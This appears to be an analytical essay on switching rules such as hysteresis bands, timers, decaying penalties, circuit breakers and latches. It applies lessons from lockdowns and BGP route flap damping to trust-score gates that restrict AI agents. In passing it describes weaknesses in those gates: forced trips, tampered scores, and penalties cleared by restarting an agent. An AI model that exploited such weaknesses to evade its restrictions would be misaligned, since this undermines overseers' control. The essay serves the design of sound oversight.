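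Epidemics grow and shrink by percentages, so the constant-rate formulas apply to the logarithm of the case count. They imply that lowering the releasing trigger should reduce average infections without changing the peak or the share of time under restriction. Ferguson and colleagues likewise found that the "off" trigger affected deaths but not peak demand for beds or the share of time under restriction. One set of their model runs assumed a somewhat more infectious virus, all four measures and an "on" trigger of 400 cases a week. The model projected 51,000 deaths over two years when restrictions ended at 75% of that trigger, 46,000 at 50% and 39,000 at 25%.

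The mathematician Timothy Gowers worked out the two triggers with pen-and-paper algebra. If infections grow at rate λ when restrictions are off and shrink at rate μ when they are on, the share of time under restriction is λ/(λ + μ), whatever the triggers, as Gowers, in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?*, points out. With an upper trigger T and a lower trigger S, the average infection rate over a cycle is

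(T − S)/(ln T − ln S).

For T = 100, this comes to 87 if restrictions end at 75, to 72 if they end at 50, and to 54 if they end at 25. The simulated deaths fell less steeply, probably because the formula leaves out the overshoot.

Gowers recommended short cycles, within reason, because he held the lower trigger fixed, and the average infection level is then smallest when the upper trigger is just above it. If the upper trigger is fixed instead, the same formula favours the lowest possible releasing trigger and therefore long cycles. His recommendation does not contradict the case for a low releasing trigger, because a safety rule normally fixes the upper trigger at the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. Gowers also doubted his result for very short cycles, because real infections do not turn from growth to decline the moment a lockdown starts.

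Denmark ran an automatic on-off rule in 2021. Stoustrup, the control engineer on the government's expert group, describes it in *Controlling a Pandemic* (2023). He estimates that infections took 10 to 15 days to show up in tests. For comparison with the Danish scheme, he ran a simplified simulation of a single national switch with an upper and a lower limit. The delay led to large overshoots, and the simulated country was open for only 5.23% of five months, which he blames on the overshoots. In the constant-rate model, delay would not change the share of time open, so his simulated epidemic probably also grew much faster than it shrank.

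Denmark instead applied restrictions separately to each parish, which had about 2,700 inhabitants on average. A parish closed its schools, clubs and sports facilities when it exceeded three limits at once, for example 400 infected people per 100,000, 2% positive tests and 20 new infections in a week. It reopened after seven consecutive days on which it was within at least one of these limits. Stoustrup calls this a dead-band, another word for a hysteresis band, but closing and reopening used the same limits. The seven-day wait slowed reopening, so the rule was closer to a dwell time.

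The parish scheme worked because outbreaks happened at different times in different parishes, so a surge in one parish could not fill the national hospitals. Denmark had comparatively few excess deaths, though Stoustrup lists demography, social conditions and the health system among the other possible reasons. A company with hundreds of AI agents, each behind its own gate, might get similar protection if their scores move independently. If all the agents run on the same model, one faulty update could push every score past the cutoff in the same week, and the gates would close and reopen together.

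Other control engineers wanted to replace on-off rules with measures that have intermediate settings. In the University of British Columbia interview *Feedback-based policy can help manage COVID-19 more effectively*, three of the university's engineers warn that an overly aggressive on-off approach can cause unmanageable swings, and give St. Louis in the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example.

The same three engineers and a biologist later simulated such a graded policy in *Pandemic Policy Design via Feedback* (van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues, 2021). They adjusted restrictions according to how far cases were from a target and for how long. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total infections after an outbreak by 80% and the average severity of restrictions by 6.7%. The shorter delay also let them use a response more than twice as strong. Updating the policy weekly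 or fortnightly worked about as well as daily, but updating it every four weeks brought the oscillations back. They describe delay as a fundamental limit that no tuning of the controller can remove.

A more radical proposal was to stop reacting to current data. In Scientific American's *The New Science of Lockdowns*, two control engineers and a mathematical biologist call it "outright dangerous" to time lockdowns by figures that reflect infections from several weeks earlier. They suggest a fixed rhythm, such as one working day followed by six days of lockdown, adjusted slowly using long-run averages. A fixed rhythm can't get caught in a feedback cycle, but it may restrict people when there is no need. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a fixed daily quota of write actions that a person revises each month.

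### Where to put the band and how wide to make it

Adding a band means moving at least one cutoff. Suppose L is the highest risk score the operator will accept, and the band is 10 points wide. If the operator centres the band on L, the agent loses its tools only at L + 5, and with the rates used above the score peaks 11 points above L. If the agent instead loses its tools at L and regains them at L − 10, the score peaks 6 points above L, the same as with a single cutoff at L. Placing the whole band at or below L therefore adds restriction but not risk.

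Even that placement lets the score overshoot. To keep the true score below L, the restriction has to come early enough to allow for both measurement error and delay:

restricting cutoff = L − E − ad.

With E = 2, a = 2 and d = 3, the agent loses its tools at 8 points below L. With a 10-point band, it regains them at 18 points below L. On a trust score, where higher is better, both cutoffs move up instead.

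Acting early matters most when the risk compounds. Van Heusden and colleagues compared three simulated policies with the same average level of restriction and the same case rates at the start and end. Holding restrictions steady led to about 48,500 infections, relaxing first and tightening later to about 95,200, and tightening first to about 34,800. An agent's errors may not multiply as infections do, so the benefit of acting early could well be smaller for agents.

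Restricted agents whose scores settle between the two cutoffs stay restricted, although a single cutoff would have released them. Some may never be released, because the score of an agent limited to reading files may level off just short of the releasing cutoff. The operator has then imposed a permanent ban without deciding to. It would be sensible to check what scores restricted agents reach before setting the releasing cutoff.

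As for the width, the minimum-spacing result gives a starting point. If the operator wants at least T days between opposite switches, and the true score moves by at most ρ points a day, then

h = 2E + ρT

is enough. With E = 2, ρ = 0.5 and T = 14, the band is 11 points wide. The operator can estimate the error by scoring an unchanged agent several times on similar work. If the errors have no firm limit, a value that covers most readings will have to do.

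Wong and colleagues warn that too wide a band delays the response to a real change, so the width should balance stability against speed. Their bound makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose each switch costs s hours of interrupted work, each extra point of width costs k hours of needless restriction, and the true score travels V points over the period. Then the total cost is lowest at

h = 2E + √(sV/k).

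If s = 2, V = 50, k = 1 and E = 2, the band comes out at 14 points. This method tends to give a wide band because the bound counts the maximum possible number of switches, which is higher than the usual number. It also assumes that noise causes the switching. If delayed feedback is the cause, each point added to the band adds a point to the swing, so reducing the delay is more effective.

### The same score, different permissions

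Two agents both have a trust score of 43. One still has its write tools, while the other lost them last week and won't get them back until its score reaches 46. The second agent's operator could fairly complain that the rule treats equal cases unequally.

One reply is that the two agents are equal only in their latest reading. Suppose both score 43 now, but a week ago the first scored 52 and the second scored 38, and the two weeks' scores are based on different actions. If the readings are equally noisy and neither agent has changed, the best estimate for each is the average of its two readings, which is 47.5 for the first and 40.5 for the second. Their histories are therefore evidence that they pose different levels of risk.

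A band between the two cutoffs is a crude way of storing evidence, because it records which cutoff the score touched last but not how long ago. If two agents have scored around 43 for six months, except that one had a single unlucky reading of 40 at the start, their histories are now practically the same. Yet the agent with that reading is still restricted. An update to the underlying model can also make the old reading irrelevant, since the reading described a different system.

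An operator who cared only about the evidence could average the score over a longer period, so that it reflects each agent's history, and go back to a single cutoff. Agents with the same record would then get the same permissions, but the averaging would add delay and the score would still cross the cutoff now and then. Separate cutoffs can treat agents with the same current score differently, and the harm done by switching justifies this. Taking tools away from an agent halfway through a job does harm that withholding them from an agent already without them does not, so there is a reason to leave each agent's permissions unchanged when the evidence is close. That seems a fair reason for a difference of a few days but is a poor one for a difference of six months, which is an argument for attaching an expiry date or a review to any restriction that stays in place because the score is between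 the two cutoffs.

A new agent has no history, so someone has to choose its starting state. Starting it without write tools is safer, but an agent that scores 43 would then have to reach 46 to get them, while an established agent that already has them keeps them down to 41. Letting the new agent propose changes for a person to approve could help it show that it can write safely, but would take up the reviewer's time.

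## Timers, decaying penalties and manual resets

A large enough error in the score can cross any hysteresis band, but a dwell time limits how often permissions can change, however noisy the score is. If a rule forbids any change within seven days of the last one, an agent's permissions can change at most five times in 30 days.

But the rule also blocks changes that ought to happen. An agent that got its write tools back by mistake would keep them for at least a week, whatever it did with them. A safer version applies the wait only to lifting a restriction. The gate can then restrict an agent at any moment, but still at most five times in 30 days, because each restriction lasts at least seven days.

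### Delays and averages

An *on-delay* delays a restriction until the score has stayed past the cutoff for a set time. An *off-delay* keeps the restriction in place until the score has stayed back on the safe side for a set time. Both filter out brief crossings. If each reading independently has a 50% chance of falling on the wrong side, it takes two readings on average to get a bad one and 62 to get five in a row. The filter works much less well on a score averaged over the last fifty actions, because five successive scores share 46 actions and one unlucky stretch can push all five past the cutoff.

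Against delayed feedback, these timers make the swings larger. In the earlier example, the risk score rises by 2 points a day with the tools, falls by 4 without them, and every switch takes effect three days late:

| Remedy | Peak above cutoff | Lowest point below cutoff | Period (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 13.5 |
| Two-day on-delay | 10 | 12 | 16.5 |
| Two-day off-delay | 6 | 20 | 19.5 |
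| Five-day average | 10 | 20 | 22.5 |

The off-delay does not change the peak and has the same effect here as an 8-point band. The on-delay adds 4 points of risk above the cutoff, so it is a poor choice where one bad action can do serious damage.

Averaging has both costs. A common form is *exponential smoothing*, in which

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new reading.

With α = 0.1, the smoothed average runs nine readings behind a steady trend and reduces independent noise to 23% of its original spread. A plain average of the last 19 readings has the same lag and noise reduction, but the smoothed average requires storing only one number. Smoothing can also hide a disastrous reading, since a single 0 lowers an agent's average trust score from 80 only to 72.

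A rule can avoid this by using the worst recent reading instead of the average. The autoscaler in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, does something similar when it decides how many copies of a program to run. Huawei Cloud's *HPA Scale-in Stabilization Window* explains that before removing any copies, the autoscaler uses the highest number recommended within a time window, five minutes by default. If the load requires ten copies at noon and between five and eight afterwards, the autoscaler keeps ten until the noon figure is five minutes old. It creates and deletes copies over and over if the window is too short, and runs copies nobody needs if the window is too long. The equivalent for an AI gate is to lift an agent's restrictions only if its worst score in the past week would have allowed it, which means that one freak reading keeps the agent restricted for a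 week.

### Internet route flap damping

All of these timers impose the same wait on steady and erratic agents. Internet engineers tried basing the wait on past behavior, and their experience is unusually well documented.

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses, called *prefixes*, they can reach. When a link fails, a router withdraws the route, and when the link recovers, it announces the route again. In the early 1990s, all routers that carried the full Internet routing table had to process each change, and the load sometimes crashed them. One crash could overload other routers.

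Fixed timers were not a good answer. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, note that BGP already had a recommended minimum interval of 30 seconds between announcements. Stopping flaps would have taken timers of tens of minutes to hours, and those would have slowed every route, including the ones that had never flapped. Their standard, RFC 2439, gives each route from each neighbouring router its own penalty:

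1. Each time the neighbour withdraws the route, the router adds a fixed amount to the penalty.
2. Between events, the penalty decays exponentially. After t minutes a penalty p has shrunk to p × 2^(−t/H), where H is the half-life.
3. When the penalty exceeds a cutoff, the router *suppresses* the route, which means that it neither uses the route nor passes it on.
4. When the penalty falls below a lower reuse limit, the router uses the route again.
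5. A maximum hold time limits how long a route can stay suppressed once it is stable.

The gap between the cutoff and the reuse limit is a hysteresis band, placed on the history of switching instead of on the signal.

On routers made by Cisco, the defaults were 1,000 points per withdrawal, a cutoff of 2,000, a reuse limit of 750 and a half-life of 15 minutes. Suppose a neighbour withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart. The first withdrawal brings the penalty to 1,000. Two minutes later it has decayed to 912, and the second withdrawal raises it to 1,912, still under the cutoff. It decays to 1,743, and the third withdrawal takes it to 2,743. The router suppresses the route, and the penalty needs

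15 × log₂(2,743/750) ≈ 28 minutes

to reach the reuse limit. So the first two flaps cost the route nothing, and the third costs it almost half an hour.

Routes that flap slowly escape suppression. If a route is withdrawn every T minutes, the penalty just after each withdrawal levels off at 1,000/(1 − 2^(−T/15)). This exceeds the 2,000 threshold only if T is less than 15, so a route that fails every 20 minutes could continue indefinitely without being suppressed. Villamizar and colleagues therefore advise a half-life considerably longer than the interval between the flaps it is meant to catch.

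Two of their other choices carry over well to AI gates. Damping delays the use of an unstable route but never its removal, and a gate should likewise delay lifting a restriction but not imposing one. They also recommend slower decay while the route is unreachable. A route that is down cannot flap, so an hour without flaps is weaker evidence of stability then than when the route is in service.

### Penalties for stable routes

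Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping could lead other networks to suppress a route for up to an hour after its own network had withdrawn it just once and announced it again.

The cause was the way BGP searches for alternative routes. When a router loses its direct route to a destination, it switches to a route through a neighbour because it cannot detect that this route depended on the same broken link. The neighbour does the same. The routers try longer and longer dead routes before the search ends, and routers further away count each announced change as a flap. In a worked example with five interconnected routers, a router just outside the group received three changed routes, at 500 points each, and then a withdrawal, at 1,000. Its penalty came to slightly less than 2,500, which takes about 26 minutes to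 decay to 750.

Mao and colleagues then simulated networks of various shapes. When every router was connected to every other, suppression began with five routers. With ten, the route took more than 33 minutes to return after the fault had cleared, and in larger groups it took up to an hour. Without damping, it took under 30 seconds. On a small part of the real Internet's layout, suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs and raised the average recovery time from under 2 seconds to about 4 minutes. They also searched one day of real routing records for sequences of ever-longer routes ending in a withdrawal. They found 8,533 that could have triggered suppression, but could not tell how many routers had actually suppressed a route.

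They proposed a fix called selective damping. Routes get steadily worse during a search but alternate between better and worse in a real flap, so the router would count only changes of direction. In their simulations, this removed the false suppressions and still caught routes that flapped continuously, with at most eight extra messages.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2005), in *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping*, found in simulations that path searching explained just 30% of the delay after a single flap. Most of the rest came from the timers. When a router's timer ran out, it released the route and sent an update, which its neighbours counted as another flap. This could restart their own waits. In one run, a router seven steps from the fault should have released the route after about 2,000 seconds, but updates from other routers' releases kept it suppressed until after 5,000. Damping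 behaved as intended only when a route flapped persistently, because the router next to the fault then blocked the route for longer than any other timer lasted. Zhang and colleagues suggested labelling every update with its original cause, so that a router would count each cause once.

AI gates could easily have the same problem. A database outage might make an agent fail thirty tool calls in a minute, and a gate that counts failed calls would record thirty faults instead of one. If agents hand work to each other, restoring one agent's tools may send the others a burst of unfamiliar jobs, and their errors on those jobs would count against them.

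### Advice withdrawn, then revised

By 2006, the routing group of RIPE, a European forum for network operators, had turned against damping. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, recommended that networks not use it because "the cure has become worse than the disease". They cited a measured case in which one withdrawal produced 41 routing events a few networks away. The original problem had also become less serious, because newer routers could handle the load. Selective damping might have helped, but neither operators nor manufacturers had shown interest in building it.

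A simpler repair came from measurement. Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues (2011), in *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, modified a working router so that it calculated every penalty but suppressed nothing, and recorded the results for a week. They found that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages. A much higher cutoff could therefore catch the worst offenders and leave most others alone:

| Cutoff | Prefixes suppressed | Share of all prefixes | Cut in update messages |
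|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.42% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the cutoff from 2,000 to 6,000 spares 90% of the prefixes that the old default would have suppressed and keeps about two-fifths of the saving. These estimates come from one router that never acted on its penalties, so they cannot show whether the timer interactions that Zhang and colleagues described would return.

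RIPE reversed its advice because of these measurements. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) called damping usable with a cutoff of at least 6,000. A year later, an Internet standard, RFC 7196, *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), set the same minimum and suggested 12,000 for cautious operators. It also proposed a test mode that calculates penalties without suppressing anything. An AI company could run a new gate this way for a few weeks to see which agents it would have restricted.

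The 2014 standard left the manufacturers' defaults unchanged to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them, which allowed the problems with those defaults to persist. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how many networks used damping. The researchers announced and withdrew test prefixes at set intervals and looked for places where the updates stopped and the route came back late. They found that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, though the true share may be higher because their method could not detect networks that damp only their own customers. Replies from almost 50 operators suggested that about 60% relied on default settings, 14 years after RIPE had advised against damping with such settings and six years after the new standard.

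Damping has two further weaknesses at any cutoff. First, an attacker can fake flaps to get a victim's prefix suppressed, and the 2014 standard's higher cutoffs make this only slightly harder. Similarly, someone could feed an AI agent impossible tasks until the gate shuts it out. Second, damping tracks penalties separately for each session. NANOG's *Announcing BGP troubleshooting work for ISPs*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, reports that this is why more than 15% of updates on AT&T's network came from persistently flapping prefixes even with damping on. A gate would have a similar weakness if restarting an agent cleared its penalty.

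### Trial re-opening

A router can safely release a suppressed route after a quiet period because it keeps receiving updates about that route. If the route is still flapping, the penalty keeps rising. An agent without write tools gives the gate no such evidence of how it would use them, so its penalty would decay on schedule whether or not anyone had fixed the fault.

Programmers met this problem with services that call other services over a network, and their usual answer is the *circuit breaker*. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* and Netflix's Hystrix library with popularising it. The breaker sits between a program and the service it calls, and it has three states, named after electrical circuits:

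- *Closed*: requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. Too many failures open it.
- *Open*: every request fails at once, without reaching the service, until a timer runs out.
- *Half-open*: a few trial requests go through. If they succeed, the breaker closes and resets its count. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker* adds that the half-open state protects a recovering service, which may handle a few requests but fail again under a flood of them. But a service that fails only under full load will pass the trial requests, so the breaker will close and then trip again, which is flapping with a longer period. Restoring traffic in stages would help, as would waiting longer after each new trip.

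Trial jobs can provide strong evidence about whether a restricted agent is still faulty. Suppose that after a restriction there is a 20% chance that the agent is still faulty, and that a faulty agent makes errors in 30% of its write jobs while a sound one makes errors in 2%. If the agent completes ten trial write jobs without an error, the odds that it is faulty are multiplied by (0.70/0.98)¹⁰, or about 0.035, and the chance falls from 20% to just under 1%. Waiting ten days without trials would leave the chance at 20%, unless such faults tend to clear up by themselves.

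The rule that any failure re-opens the breaker is strict. A sound agent would pass ten such trials 82% of the time, but fifty only 36% of the time. Ten trials are also unlikely to reveal rare faults, since an agent that ruins one job in a hundred passes them 90% of the time. It takes about 300 clean trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

Trials suit network services because a failed request usually does little harm and the trial requests are ordinary traffic. For an agent, the operator would have to arrange both conditions, for example by drawing the trial jobs at random from its normal work and running them on a copy of the data. Choosing easy jobs instead would provide little evidence of how the agent performs on its normal work.

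### When a person should reset the restriction

Many industrial safety devices don't release by themselves. When the pressure in a boiler gets too high, a safety trip shuts off the burner. With the burner off, the pressure falls whatever made it rise, so a normal reading doesn't show that the fault has gone. The trip therefore stays latched until an operator has looked for the cause and reset it. Even after an operator resets an emergency-stop button, the machine needs a separate command to start.

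Software can have latches too. The Kubernetes design document *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* describes a setting that lets the autoscaler add copies of a program but not remove them, so that a separate process can control the reduction.

Whether a latch is worth its cost depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that the fault is still there when the signal recovers, and X the harm if the gate restores the tools anyway. A human review costs R, keeping the agent shut out until the review costs S, and the reviewer misses a share m of the remaining faults. Automatic release has an expected loss of pX. The latch costs R + S plus the faults the reviewer misses, pmX, so it is the cheaper choice if

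p(1 − m)X > R + S.

If p = 20%, m = 25%, a review costs $200 and a day's lost work costs $500, the latch is worth its cost when a wrong release would do more than about $4,700 of harm. Automatic release is probably fine for an agent that sorts incoming email, but probably not for one that can delete customer records. After ten clean trials, p is under 1% and the break-even harm rises above $100,000, though the trials also have a cost.

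The value of p depends mostly on whether anyone can trust the signal after a trip. A room thermostat measures the same air whether the heating is on or off, so automatic release works well. With the boiler and the restricted agent, the restriction improves the reading, so p stays close to its value at the time of the trip. The same is true if someone may have tampered with the signal, since an attacker who lowered a risk score once can do it again.

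Latches fail when trips are frequent, because reviewers stop looking closely, as nurses did with repeated alarms, and m approaches 100%. At that point, the latch incurs R + S each time and prevents almost nothing. If nobody is responsible for resetting the latch, a precaution meant to last a day can also become permanent. And an attacker who can force a single trip can keep an agent out of service until a person intervenes, whereas a timer would eventually let it back in.

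A decaying penalty can limit human review to agents whose faults recur frequently. Suppose each trip adds 1 to a penalty with a half-life of 30 days. The gate releases the agent automatically unless the penalty passes 2.5, at which point the restriction latches until a person reviews it. Three trips eight days apart would bring the penalty to 2.52 and latch the restriction. An agent that trips every three weeks would reach the latch on its seventh trip, while one that trips every two months would never reach it.

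## Trust tiers that widen and narrow an AI agent's permissions

The AWS trust score combines several of these remedies. An agent needs a higher score to gain permissions than to keep them, and must hold that score for a while, but it can lose permissions immediately. AWS concludes that "An agent at a boundary cannot flap between tiers." AWS has published no results from use, so arithmetic is the only way to check the claim for now. Other work in this area also lacks such results. Goujon (2026), an IBM architect whose book *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* has an appendix on dwell time and delay, states that none of the book's figures is a measurement.

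The AWS design has four tiers:

| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list | None (every new agent starts here) |
| 2, Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk operations | 46 |
| 3, Trusted | 71–90 | Also execute and modify; people review anomalies | 76 |
| 4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people only audit afterwards | 96 |

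An agent moves up when its score has stayed at the entry level for a full rolling window of fifty consecutive scores. Each score covers the last fifty actions, so a promotion depends on 99 actions. An agent moves down as soon as one score falls below its tier's range.

An agent moves to a lower tier, whatever its average, if its safety measure falls below a separate floor or if instructions planted by an attacker are detected. After a safety failure, the system also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its tests. Human operators can lower the safety measure by rejecting the agent's proposals. If they reject 30% of them, the measure cannot exceed 70, however well the agent does on the automatic checks.

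When one agent delegates a job to another, the job runs at the lowest tier in the chain, so no agent can use delegation to gain permissions it hasn't earned. This makes the chain's tier less stable than those of its members. If five agents each hold tier 3 for 90% of the time, independently of one another, the chain holds it for only 59%.

### A 5-point band against sampling error

Each tier's entry score lies 5 points above its floor, which gives a hysteresis band of 5 points. To see whether that is wide enough, take a simple case in which every action either passes or fails, the actions are independent and count equally, and the agent's true pass rate is a steady 90%. The standard deviation of the pass rate over fifty actions is then

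√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points, almost the width of the band. Two separate windows of fifty actions would differ by 5 points or more about 40% of the time, even though the agent had not changed.

AWS averages five measures, which may cancel out some of the noise. If each measure passes 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the total falls to 1.9 points when the measures are independent, but stays at 4.2 when all five always pass or fail together. The true figure is probably in between, since a botched job tends to look inaccurate, inconsistent and inefficient at once.

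How often an agent's score falls below the floor by chance depends heavily on whether the measures move together. An agent in tier 3 with a true score of 80 is 9 points above the floor. If the measures move together, chance alone takes its score below 71 about once every 140 actions on average. If they are independent, this happens less than once in 10,000 actions. Repeatedly scoring an unchanged agent would show which case is closer.

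The fifty-score rule guards well against mistaken promotions. An agent with a true score of 70 belongs in tier 2. If its measures move together, it scores 76 or higher about 22% of the time, but its last fifty scores are all that high only about 2% of the time. A single low score, however, is enough to demote an agent, and one that drops from tier 3 by chance needs at least 52 more actions to return, and usually more. The rule therefore keeps an agent from changing tiers every few actions, as it could under a single cutoff, but noise can still move an unchanged agent down and up again over a few hundred actions.

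### When promotion itself lowers the score

The design can also produce the feedback cycle, even without noise in the scores, because promotion brings harder work, which lowers the score. Suppose an agent does only the work of its current tier, and scores 80 on tier 2 work and 68 on tier 3 work. Its overall score is the unweighted average across its last fifty actions.

1. At promotion, all fifty actions in the window are tier 2 work, and the score is 80. Each tier 3 action replaces an 80 with a 68, which lowers the average by 12/50 = 0.24 points. After 38 actions the score is 70.88, and the agent drops to tier 2.
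2. The window now holds 38 tier 3 actions and 12 older tier 2 actions. The next 12 actions replace 80s with 80s, so the score does not move.
3. After that, each action replaces a 68 with an 80. It takes 22 more actions, or 34 since the demotion, for the score to reach 76.16.
4. The score has to stay at that level for fifty readings, counting this one. The agent returns to tier 3 on the 83rd action after its demotion, when the window again holds only tier 2 work.

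The cycle takes 121 actions and repeats indefinitely, so an agent that takes about 120 actions a day is demoted and promoted about once a day. The fifty-score rule only slows the cycle. Without it, the agent would return after 34 actions and the cycle would last 72.

Under AWS's rule, the agent's score of 80 on tier 2 work counts as evidence about tier 3 work, where the agent is below standard. In each cycle, 38 actions then provide evidence that it is below standard, but the rolling window discards that evidence over the next 83 actions.

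A wide enough band would prevent this. Let D be the drop in score that promotion causes, F the floor of the higher tier and P the score needed to enter it. An agent that scores s on the easier work moves up if s ≥ P and stays up if s − D ≥ F. Every agent that meets the first condition also meets the second if

P − F ≥ D.

The band therefore has to be at least as wide as the drop in score that promotion causes, plus a margin for noise. With a drop of 12 points and a band of 5, every agent that scores at least 76 but less than 83 on tier 2 work cycles between tiers 2 and 3. A 12-point band would raise the entry score to 83 and keep the agent in the example in tier 2, which seems right because it would score only 68 on tier 3 work.

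Not all of an agent's work changes after a promotion. If only 40% of its jobs are the harder kind, its average score drops by 4.8 points, so a 5-point band is just wide enough. Operators can measure the drop by comparing agents' average scores before promotion with their scores once the window has filled with new work. Leaving out agents that soon lost the higher tier would understate the drop.

A wider band is still a crude remedy, because the drop differs from agent to agent. Scoring each kind of work separately would deal with the cause. kenschachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a system that keeps a trust score for each pair of agent and task category. A new pair starts with every success rate treated as equally likely, and its score gradually drifts back towards that uncertainty if the agent stops doing that kind of work. Good tier 2 work would therefore not erase a poor record on tier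 3 work. Over time, the tier 3 score would become uncertain but not good, so the agent would still need some way to show improvement, such as the trial jobs that a circuit breaker allows.

AWS's design mixes synthetic test cases with known correct handling into a small share of each agent's traffic. If agents in every tier faced the same test cases, the results would not depend on their current permissions. But the system hides blocked tools from restricted agents, so the test would have to run in a separate copy of the environment where those tools are available.

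Another option is to avoid broad tiers for the riskiest work. In other guidance, AWS recommends tying any standing approval to a specific command or resource. For the highest-risk operations, it recommends either no standing approval or one that people must reconfirm at set intervals. These permissions don't depend on an agent's average score, so that score can't trigger a cycle, but someone has to do the approving.

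### Fast restriction and slow release

A design can also keep good agents restricted because of false alarms. This risk is greatest when a single failure restricts an agent and lifting the restriction takes a long run of successes.

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes such a rule. The oversight it requires for an action ranges from letting the agent act alone, through having a person confirm a draft, to blocking the action until a person authorises it. The document, dated August 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the Internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

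When a check on the agent's work fails, the requirement for that class of action immediately rises by one level. It falls by one level only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for a set number of rounds. Zagarella's reason is that a missed safety event is much worse than a period of extra oversight.

The AWS design is similar, but it demotes an agent based on its average score or a few special events, whereas Zagarella's rule reacts to any failed check. Zagarella's draft also defines a lower threshold for the pass rate, with a hysteresis band in which nothing changes. This band conflicts with the failed-check rule, under which any single failure raises the requirement, even when the pass rate is inside the band.

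How harsh the rule is for a sound agent depends on false alarms. If a check wrongly fails sound work with probability f, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarms per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

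Suppose one failure restricts an agent and n clean checks in a row release it. The agent is unrestricted only when its last n checks were all clean, so the same percentages give the share of time a perfectly sound agent would spend restricted. With a 2% false-alarm rate and fifty clean checks required, that share is 64%.

More levels can make matters worse. After each change of level, the agent moves to lighter oversight if it completes fifty clean checks, or to stricter oversight if a false alarm comes first. With the same figures, the false alarm comes first 64% of the time. If there are four levels, a sound agent spends about 48% of its time at the strictest and only 9% at the most relaxed. The agent drifts towards less oversight only if (1 − f)ⁿ is more than one half, which means n must be below about 0.69/f. At a 2% false-alarm rate, that limits the requirement to 34 clean checks.

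These figures assume that release requires a perfect run. Zagarella's pass-rate threshold can be more lenient. The draft warns that too long a window makes recovery from a false failure disproportionately slow, and it recommends setting the window by how serious an action's consequences are.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the restriction does. If the agent has to send its work to a reviewer, the work can continue, but the reviewer will mostly see sound actions. Too many requests can make reviewers careless, just as repeated alarms can make nurses careless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue".

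One remedy is to require more than one failure before restricting the agent. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least three false alarms in fifty checks is about 8%, compared with 64% for at least one. The drawback is a slower response to real faults. An agent that fails 20% of its checks has its first failure after five checks on average and its third after fifteen, so it would take about ten more actions before being restricted. That delay matters little if the failures are badly formatted reports, but it is far too long if they are deleted customer records.

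A system can therefore treat signals differently depending on how serious and reliable they are. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, separates signals that trigger automatic demotion from softer warnings, such as a gradual rise in how often people override the agent or a cluster of similar small errors. These warnings go into a queue for human review within 24 hours. Review slows the response to ambiguous cases but avoids restricting an agent because of a single one.

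The opposite extreme is a controller that can only tighten restrictions. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose one that can lower an agent's risk thresholds or stop the agent, but can never raise the thresholds again, so that attackers cannot induce it to loosen them. Such a controller cannot oscillate, but it has the drawbacks of a latch. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical tests for later work.

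### Safety failures that a good average can hide

A weighted average lets strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. In the AWS design, an agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 80, enough to enter tier 3. AWS guards against this with its separate safety floor.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues that such protection should be the general rule in work where an error could seriously affect people's health, legal rights or physical safety. Under its proposal, an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory condition, or *gate*, and an unevaluated gate counts as failed. The gates are *non-compensatory*, meaning that good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. Averages can help reviewers decide what to examine more closely, but cannot be used to authorise an action.

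His example of the danger comes from a software vendor's introductory documentation. It quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A request for someone's login details has a weight of 0.45, so even if the system is 85% sure that a message contains one, the message scores only

0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

and escapes quarantine if the other two risks are absent.

To compare the two approaches, Zabolotnii constructed 174 proposed file changes by a coding agent, 87 with a deliberate fault and 87 harmless. Of the faulty changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent for human review. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the weighted score let through 56 of the 63 and all 24 of the review cases. The gates stopped all 63 but initially let through 7 of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors on those same cases, the gates stopped all 87 faulty changes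 but also refused 2 of the 87 harmless ones.

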